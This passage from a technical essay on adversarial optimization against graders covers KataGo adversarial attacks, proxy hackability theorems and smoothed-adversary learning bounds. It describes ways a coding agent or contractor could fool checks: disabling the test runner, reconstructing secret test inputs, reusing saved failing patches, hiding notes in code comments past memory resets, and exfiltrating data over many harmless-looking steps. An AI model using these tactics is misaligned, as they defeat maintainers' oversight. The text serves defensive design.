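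Garrabrant's other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an opponent has almost no influence over which option is selected. Suppose someone with a complicated goal that includes travelling to Mars uses a complicated search to find a plan. An adversary within the search might propose building a superintelligence that gets the person to Mars and also kills them. If the proxy is only the speed of arrival, a plan that also kills the person may lose to a faster plan that doesn't.

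The fastest plan, however, probably involves accelerations that no passenger would survive. The method removes adversarial Goodhart by accepting extremal Goodhart at its worst, and Garrabrant himself says it is not a good plan. It also works only if the addition lowers the plan's score. A pass-or-fail grader gives a patch the same score with or without a hidden fault, so harder optimization does not separate the two.

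### Attempts to harden Go programs

The board game Go gives unusually clear evidence about defences that offer no proof. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to estimate each player's chance of winning and a search to look ahead. The estimate is its proxy M, and the game's actual result is G. The failure set is the set of lost positions that the network rates as won. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so P is the distribution of positions from those games.

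*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo. It lets KataGo form a group of stones that loops back on itself, then captures the group, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. This cyclic attack won 97 percent of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although the attacker otherwise plays badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

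In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They chose Go because it should favour the defender, since the program is far stronger than any person who might attack it, the opponent has few legal moves, and human beginners can learn to avoid the trap. The attackers had gray-box access, meaning they could run the defended network on any position but could not see its parameters.

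For the first defence, KataGo's developer added cyclic positions to the training data. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the researchers trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained an attacker against the new defender. The third replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board mainly through local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Training on known attacks worked well against those attacks, but newly trained attackers did much better. In this table, search is the number of positions the defender examines for each move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play:

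| Defended program | New attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more positions | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
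| The same | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training this attacker took 6 percent as much computation as training its victim. The figure was less than 5 percent for the separately trained attacker and 26 percent for the last attacker of the arms race. The 4 percent in the table shows that the defences made some attacks harder, but they did not rule out any kind of attack.

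The arms race also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 looked fairly safe because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The last attacker then beat every defender in the series, even with heavy search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers probably got stuck during training, not that those defenders were better.

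In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains that corrections do not generalize because cyclic positions differ in many features, including the size of the loop, the space inside it, and the number of moves needed to capture each group. These features combine into an enormous number of cases, and each attacker stops after finding one or two that work. If only ten yes-or-no features mattered, there would be 1,024 kinds of position, and nine attackers that found two kinds each would reveal at most 18.

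Secrecy would not have been a complete defence either. The original attacker won only 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer program, but it had never played that program in training and had no other information about it.

Later work has reduced the problem without solving it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games that started from cyclic positions, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70 percent of the time and the combined network 24 percent of the time. But nobody retrained the attacker against the new network, and in the experiments of Tseng and colleagues, retraining the attacker defeated each defence. In a podcast interview, published in edited form as Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu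 says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is unsolved.

The result is discouraging for designers who hope that a more capable grader will automatically be robust. It applies less directly to an indifferent optimizer, because a Go attacker wants the defender to lose and so seeks the lowest G. These attackers also played an enormous number of training games against a defender that never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defender that updates itself while the attacker is still learning, which would remove that advantage, but they did not test one.

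### Why a guarantee has to leave something out

Could a designer avoid these difficulties with a proxy that never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one? A theorem by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, shows that this is almost never possible. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. Let G(π) and M(π) be the total goal value and proxy value that a policy π achieves on average. The proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

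G(π) > G(π′) but M(π′) > M(π).

If the set of policies contains some policy and all sufficiently similar ones, then every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the goal does, or the proxy or the goal gives them all the same value.

The reason is that each policy corresponds to a list of action frequencies, as in the work of Karwowski and colleagues, and G and M are weighted sums of those frequencies. If the weights differ in more than scale, some small change in the frequencies raises M and lowers G. For example, suppose G counts the hours an agent spends on repair, while M counts hours of repair and hours of writing comments equally. An agent that spends one hour less on repair, one hour less waiting and two hours more writing comments lowers G by 1 and raises M by 1.

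The 2026 paper's more general proof shows that the result still holds if the designer admits only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. But if every admitted policy is within 0.1 of the best possible G, a reversal between two of them lowers G by at most 0.1. The theorem establishes that reversals exist, but not that they are large or that an optimizer will find them.

According to a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues, useful proxies that are not hackable do exist on a finite set of policies. The 2026 paper corrects this theorem slightly by excluding a degenerate case in which all the frequency lists lie on one line. These useful proxies work by ignoring some differences between policies. For example, if three policies have G values of 1, 2 and 3, a proxy that gives them 0, 0 and 1 never reverses a preference.

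But a proxy that avoids reversals may still lack the one-sided property. If three policies have G values of −10, −5 and 3 and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 1, no preference is reversed, yet an optimizer could choose the policy with a G of −5 because it ties for the top score. Conversely, a grader may rank two excellent patches in the wrong order and still accept no bad ones. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the one-sided property, but it does mean that the designer has to restrict the policies or ask for less than a correct ranking of every pair.

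*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result to agents that plan with a learned *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to. Here the designer's reward is correct, but the agent computes it from imperfect predictions. M(π) is the value the model predicts for a policy π, and G(π) is the policy's true value. On any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently similar ones, a world model that doesn't rank policies exactly by their true value must reverse the order of some pair, again apart from trivial cases. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable reward do not guarantee a useful world model without reversals.

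The paper therefore asks for less, and tolerates reversals unless both gaps exceed ε. Let w be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any situation and action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1. No pair of policies exceeds the tolerance if the agent's effective planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to it, is at most

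H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/w)].

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√w. A model with a maximum error of 1 percent is safe for 11 steps, and one with a maximum error of 0.01 percent is safe for 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. Within the horizon, the predicted value of any policy is within ε of its real value, no matter which search method found it or how strong that method is. The policy that the model rates highest is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one.

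Establishing w is difficult because it is the worst error over all situations and actions, including those that have not been tested. Average accuracy on recorded data does not bound w, and a planner that searches for high predicted values may end up where the error is largest.

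## Choosing a guarantee when the search is strong but limited

Many optimizers fall between a blind search and an unrestricted opponent. Suppose a contractor wants bad patches accepted, knows the tests and sees every verdict, but can choose only from 1,000 new drafts that the maintainer's own model writes for each request. Although the contractor's aim and knowledge suggest an attack, the density ratio of submitted patches to the model's drafts cannot exceed 1,000, however the contractor chooses.

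### An adaptive opponent under a cap

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, study opponents of this kind. In each round, a *smoothed adversary* sees all earlier inputs and decisions and picks a distribution, and the next input is a random draw from it. The density of this distribution can be at most C times that of a fixed base distribution, where C is written in the paper as 1/σ. If C = 1, every input is an independent draw from the base, while without a cap the opponent can submit anything. The base in their paper is uniform, but Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, note that their results for such opponents hold for any base the learner knows, such as P.

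The learner here is a grader that judges whether each input is acceptable and then receives the correct answer. Its *regret* is how many more mistakes it makes than the best single rule in some class, chosen in hindsight.

*Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) gives an example in which an unrestricted opponent defeats a very simple grader. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and those above an unknown threshold are acceptable. The opponent always submits the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie. Either answer is possible there, so the opponent can make any verdict wrong. Each mistake halves the interval, but the smaller interval also has a midpoint, so the mistakes never end. A smoothed adversary cannot aim so precisely. After 20 mistakes the interval is about a millionth wide, and with C = 1,000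 and a uniform base, the next input has at most a 0.1 percent chance of landing in it.

*Online Learning* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) shows that even exponentially small noise in the opponent's choices is enough to make it possible to learn half-spaces, which are rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary.

A grader can learn a class of rules from independent inputs if the class's VC dimension v is finite, but learning against an unrestricted opponent requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs that an opponent can present in sequence, choosing each one after the previous answer, such that every possible series of answers fits some rule in the class. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can keep halving the interval where the threshold could lie.

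The main result of the 2021 paper is that a smoothed adversary belongs with independent inputs, even though it adapts. Over T rounds, the regret is at most about

√(T · v · ln(TC/v)) + v · ln(TC/v),

leaving out constants and smaller logarithms. With a million rounds and v = 10, this is about 10,800 mistakes for C = 1 and 13,800 for C = 1,000. Letting the opponent adapt and concentrate its choices a thousandfold raises the bound by only about a quarter.

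So if something enforces the cap, adaptation alone does not require a worst-case guarantee. But the result covers a grader that learns the truth after every verdict, and a maintainer can seldom arrange that. It also allows more than 1 percent of verdicts to be wrong.

Adaptation can still make a difference under other limits. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, let the opponent choose from an arbitrary set of distributions. For linear rules, a set that permits learning against an opponent who fixes every choice in advance also permits it against one who adapts, though perhaps more slowly. For some other simple classes, some sets permit learning only if the opponent doesn't adapt. Whether learning is possible depends on how much probability the opponent can put on the inputs about which two rules disagree.

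### Why the coupling argument works

Before the first round, the grader chooses a finite list of rules such that every rule in the class agrees with some rule on the list for all but a small fraction ε of P. Such a list exists whenever the class has finite VC dimension. The grader then gives more weight to the listed rules with better records. This standard method does almost as well as the best rule on the list.

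The remaining danger is that inputs keep landing where the best rule in the class differs from its stand-in on the list. For any one such region, the cap limits the expected number of inputs that land there to TCε, even if the opponent adapts. But there may be infinitely many such regions, and the number must be small for all of them at once. The usual proof of this requires independent inputs, and an adaptive opponent makes each input depend on the earlier ones.

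Haghtalab and colleagues solve this with a *coupling*, which produces two random processes together so that one can be compared with the other. Suppose the opponent picks a set S that holds 1/C of the base probability and receives a random member of it. The same thing can happen in another way:

1. Draw k inputs from P without looking at S.
2. If any of them lie in S, give the opponent one of those at random.
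3. If none do, draw a fresh member of S.

The opponent still receives a random member of S, but that member now almost always comes from a batch that did not depend on the opponent's plans. The chance that a whole batch misses S is (1 − 1/C)^k. With C = 1,000 and k = 10,000, the chance of a miss in any of 100 rounds is less than 0.5 percent. The opponent's 100 inputs therefore almost certainly lie among a million independent draws from P. The proofs for independent data apply to the million draws, and a region that contains hardly any of them can contain hardly any of the opponent's inputs. The argument also covers any other distribution within the cap, because each is a mixture of random draws from sets at least as large as S.

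The comparison works only for harms that extra inputs cannot undo. In another problem from the same paper, vectors of length at most 1 arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must give each a plus or minus sign to keep their running sum small. A researcher faces a similar task when assigning patients to two balanced groups as they arrive. Extra vectors can cancel an imbalance, so a small sum for the larger set does not imply a small sum for the opponent's own vectors. In n dimensions, an adaptive opponent with a cap of 20n²T² can force the sum to grow like √(T/n). If each distribution must also vary equally in every direction, the sum grows only like the square of a logarithm. A density cap alone therefore doesn't protect against every harm that accumulates over many rounds.

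### When the grader does not know the base

The grader must know P or be able to sample from it to draw up its list. A maintainer who runs the model can do this, but one who receives patches from a contractor's private model cannot. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gives a method for the second case, with regret of about √(v · T · C), and proves that no method can do substantially better in general. The cap C now enters through a square root instead of a logarithm. With a million rounds, v = 10 and C = 100,000, every method makes at least 41,000 mistakes on some problem, even though one rule in the class is always right. The formula for a known P gives about 15,400, again leaving out constants. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) finds a similar gap for learners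 that report probabilities instead of verdicts.

The list of rules can also be too long for a computer to track. With v = 10 and ε = 0.001, the standard bound on its length is about 10^46 rules. Haghtalab and colleagues replace the list with one call per round to an ordinary training routine, and obtain a regret of about √(T · v · √C). For the earlier case with C = 1,000, this is roughly 17,800 mistakes instead of 13,800, so the guarantee for a practical method may not be much weaker.

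### One hundred rounds and one fifty-step plan

Most graders do not learn the truth after each verdict, so the calculation for a fixed grader matters more in practice. If one draft in a million is in the failure set F, the coverage bound limits the chance of a failure with best-of-1,000 to 0.1 percent per request. This limit holds even if the contractor uses everything learned from earlier requests, because each request draws 1,000 fresh drafts. Over 100 requests, the chance of at least one failure is therefore at most 10 percent.

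The contractor's intentions make little difference to this bound. Only 9.5 percent of such series of 100,000 drafts contain a failing draft, so a hostile contractor who recognizes every failing draft and submits one whenever possible succeeds in 9.5 percent of series.

Suppose an agent carries out a 50-step plan that can be harmful only as a whole. For example, each step might move a little data to a place where that data alone would be harmless. If the base model chooses between two options with equal probability at each step, and exactly one of the 2^50 possible sequences is harmful, it produces the harmful plan about once in 10^15 attempts. An optimizer that doubles the probability of the harmful plan's option at every step produces that plan every time. The density ratio is only 2 for each choice, but it is 2^50, or about 10^15, for the whole plan, so the coverage bound gives no protection.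 If one plan in a million were harmful, 20 doublings would raise the bound to 100 percent.

The two cases differ in what counts as a failure. The series of 100 requests fails only if some single patch is bad. A bad patch is rare in every round, so the maintainer can add up 100 small probabilities, even though the total density ratio for the series could be as high as 1,000^100. The plan becomes harmful through a combination of steps, none of which is rare on its own, and the ratios of those steps multiply.

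Failure can still be unlikely when the bound is empty, since the optimizer may not favour the harmful sequence. But the designer then needs evidence about which sequences it does favour.

An agent that drafts two options for each of 50 steps and keeps the better one writes only 100 drafts, yet the ratio for its plan can approach 2^50. The designer can restore the bound by having the agent write 1,000 complete plans and keep the best, which takes far more work but caps the ratio at 1,000. The agent could also choose step by step under the same cap if it raised the probability of each choice by at most about 15 percent. The designer can also look for a single step that the plan would need in order to do harm, such as sending data outside the company. If the base model takes that step at most once in a million opportunities and the optimizer at most doubles its probability, the risk over 50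 steps is at most 0.01 percent.

Both calculations are valid only if the base rate holds after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose the model writes a destructive patch once in a million drafts overall, but once in 1,000 when the previous build has failed. A contractor who first breaks the build and then draws 1,000 drafts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one destructive patch to submit.

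### What removes the cap

The cap in these examples exists because the contractor can only pick from fresh drafts. Several ordinary features of AI agents remove this physical limit or make it irrelevant.

An agent that uses tools to edit a draft, copy code from elsewhere or run a program that generates patches no longer draws from P, so the density ratio can't be estimated from the number of drafts it has read. If its program tries ten million variants, the relevant N is at least ten million, even though the maintainer sees only one submission. The variants may also be patches that the base model would almost never write.

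Memory lets the process reuse a discovery. Suppose the contractor may save old drafts. The chance of at least one failure in 100 requests is still at most 10 percent, because the contractor has seen only 100,000 drafts. But a contractor who finds a failing draft that suits every request can submit it for every later request, which raises the expected number of failures from 0.1 to almost 5. Over 10,000 requests, the expected number rises from 10 to about 9,000.

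The grader's replies are dangerous mainly when the process can use them to change what it produces. The 10 percent limit already allows for a contractor who knows everything about the grader, so replies add no risk beyond that limit as long as the contractor can only draw fresh drafts. But if the developer retrains the model on patches that passed, P changes. A trick that starts in one draft in a million and becomes twice as common with each round of training appears in nearly every draft after 20 rounds.

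Researchers in *adaptive data analysis* have worked out how much an opponent can learn from replies. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) defines the problem as a game in which an analyst asks a series of questions about a population, and a mechanism that holds n random samples must answer each one accurately for the whole population. The analyst may base each question on the earlier answers. A maintainer plays the same game when reporting the share of secret test inputs that each program passes.

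*Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) describes an attack on every mechanism whose answers depend only on the values at the sample points. After about n² accurate answers, the analyst can reconstruct most of the sample, then ask a question for which the sample is misleading. With 600 secret test inputs, n² is 360,000 submissions, ignoring constant factors. The contractor could then write a program that works on those inputs and hardly any others, with M near 1 and G near 0. According to *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023), the attack needs only moderate computing power and succeeds even when the population is uniform, so a harmless distribution of inputs does not prevent it.

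Actions that affect the grader change the failure set, so the old estimate of P(F) no longer applies, even if each draft's density ratio stays below 1,000. In the example where 2 drafts in 100 are correct and 97 fail at least one test, a patch that disables the test runner makes every later draft pass, and 98 percent of those drafts are wrong. If the maintainer cannot prevent such patches, the failure set must include them, however good the rest of their code is. The bound then limits the chance that such a patch is accepted, but not what happens afterwards.

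### Natural analysts

The reconstruction attack requires an analyst who uses every answer with great precision. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, ask how much better the guarantees become if the analyst adapts in a more ordinary way. They describe the analyst's knowledge by a hidden state h, which changes with each answer a:

h_t = ψ_t(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

The next question depends only on h_t. A *progressive* analyst gives more weight to recent answers. If two such analysts with different states receive the same answer, the distance between their states shrinks to at most λ < 1 times its previous value. A *conservative* analyst relies on early answers and reacts less and less to new ones.

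Suppose λ = 0.9, each answer moves the state by at most 1, and the analyst records the state to three decimal places. The combined effect of all answers more than 88 questions old is below 0.001, which is too small to record. Only the last 88 answers can influence the next question, so the number of possible questions at any point stays limited no matter how long the process runs. The counting argument for secret tests therefore gives a much better bound.

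The table below compares how many samples are needed to keep the error at a given level over a million questions. The numbers leave out constants and some logarithms, so only large differences between them matter.

| Analyst | Samples needed grow like | For a million questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes all questions in advance | log t | 14 |
| Progressive, λ = 0.9 | K · log t, with K ≈ 22 | 300 |
| Progressive, λ = 0.99 | K · log t, with K ≈ 460 | 6,300 |
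| Any analyst, with noise added to the answers | √t | 1,000 |
| Any analyst, with exact answers | t | 1,000,000 |

At λ = 0.99, the bound that assumes the analyst is forgetful is worse than the bound from adding noise and assuming nothing about the analyst. The forgetfulness assumption helps only if the analyst forgets fairly quickly or asks a very large number of questions.

Some standard algorithms satisfy these definitions. For example, gradient descent with shrinking steps is a conservative analyst, and Zrnic and Hardt suggest that this helps explain why it overfits less than one would expect given its adaptivity. The model therefore supports an intermediate guarantee when the designer knows the optimizer's update rule.

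It gives less support for AI agents, because checking how much a trained agent has forgotten is harder than counting drafts. Zrnic and Hardt prove that merely hiding all but the last few questions and answers from an analyst does not help in general, since the analyst can store a record of earlier answers in each new question. A developer might likewise clear a coding agent's memory after each patch, but the agent could leave notes in its code comments. They also prove that without a limit on the precision of the state, a progressive analyst can overfit as badly as one with a perfect memory, because old information shrinks but remains in the later decimal places.

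### Questions for choosing a guarantee

A designer can settle most cases by asking these questions in order:

1. What counts as a failure? If a single output can be a failure by itself, the designer can add up the risks of separate rounds. If only a whole plan can fail, the cap has to apply to whole plans.
2. How does the process produce its outputs? If it only picks from fresh draws, C is the number of draws. If it can also edit, use tools or learn, the designer has to calculate the density ratio of each output and reject those above C. If that is impossible, there is no cap, and the designer should go straight to the last question.
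3. What carries over from one round to the next? Saved outputs, hidden notes and changes to the grader all allow one failure to cause many more. The designer should remove them, or else use the bound only for the chance of a first failure.
4. Is C · P(F), multiplied by the number of rounds, small enough? The estimate of P(F) must come from tests on the base distribution and must hold after any history that the process can bring about. If the result is acceptable, an average-case guarantee is enough.
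5. Which failures still need a worst-case guarantee? Often these are only the ones that nobody could reverse. A maintainer can run every patch in an environment where it cannot delete users' files, and rely on the coverage bound for ordinary bugs.

The optimizer's motives matter only for the last question. There, a designer who knows that the optimizer is indifferent may be able to accept a somewhat weaker property. For the first four questions, a hostile process under an enforced cap is safer than a well-meaning one without a cap.

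### The cost of each mistake

A designer who treats an adaptive search as only a shift in distribution will have false assurance. In the example of the contractor with a memory, the maintainer expects 10 bad patches in 10,000 requests but may get 9,000. An audit of random drafts from the base model would not reveal the problem, because the model still writes only one failing draft in a million.

The opposite mistake is to treat mere selection as an attack. This mistake is harder to notice because the harm is useful work that never gets done. Suppose a maintainer uses best-of-1,000 with an enforced cap, but still demands a formal proof for every patch. In the work of Ma and colleagues, only 56 percent of model-written specifications passed an audit. At that rate, about 440 of every 1,000 requests would end without a usable specification, while the proof requirement would prevent at most one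 expected failure. This is worthwhile only if one failure is at least 440 times as bad as one missing repair.

That figure applies when the maintainer is certain of the cap. Suppose instead there is a probability p that the contractor has found a way around the cap, in which case every patch is bad. The expected number of failures in 1,000 requests is then at most 1 + 999p. If p is 1 percent, proofs are worthwhile once a failure is 40 times as bad as a missing repair. If p is 10 percent, about 4 times is enough. A small doubt about the cap can therefore matter more than the measured failure rate.

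A designer who assumes an unrestricted opponent may also conclude that no guarantee is possible, as with thresholds. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) gives a guarantee without limiting the opponent, by comparing the grader with a weaker standard. Under this standard, a rule gets credit for an input only if it is also right about every other input within a distance γ. For thresholds between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.001, the grader makes at most about 2,700 more mistakes in a million rounds than the best rule under that standard. The weaker standard works well for measurements, where such small differences rarely matter, but poorly for software, where a single character can matter.

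For software, making the cap more certain is usually better. The maintainer can run the model directly instead of accepting finished patches, start each request without saved drafts, and keep the tests where no patch can change them. These measures reduce p for every later request and don't require anyone to write a specification.
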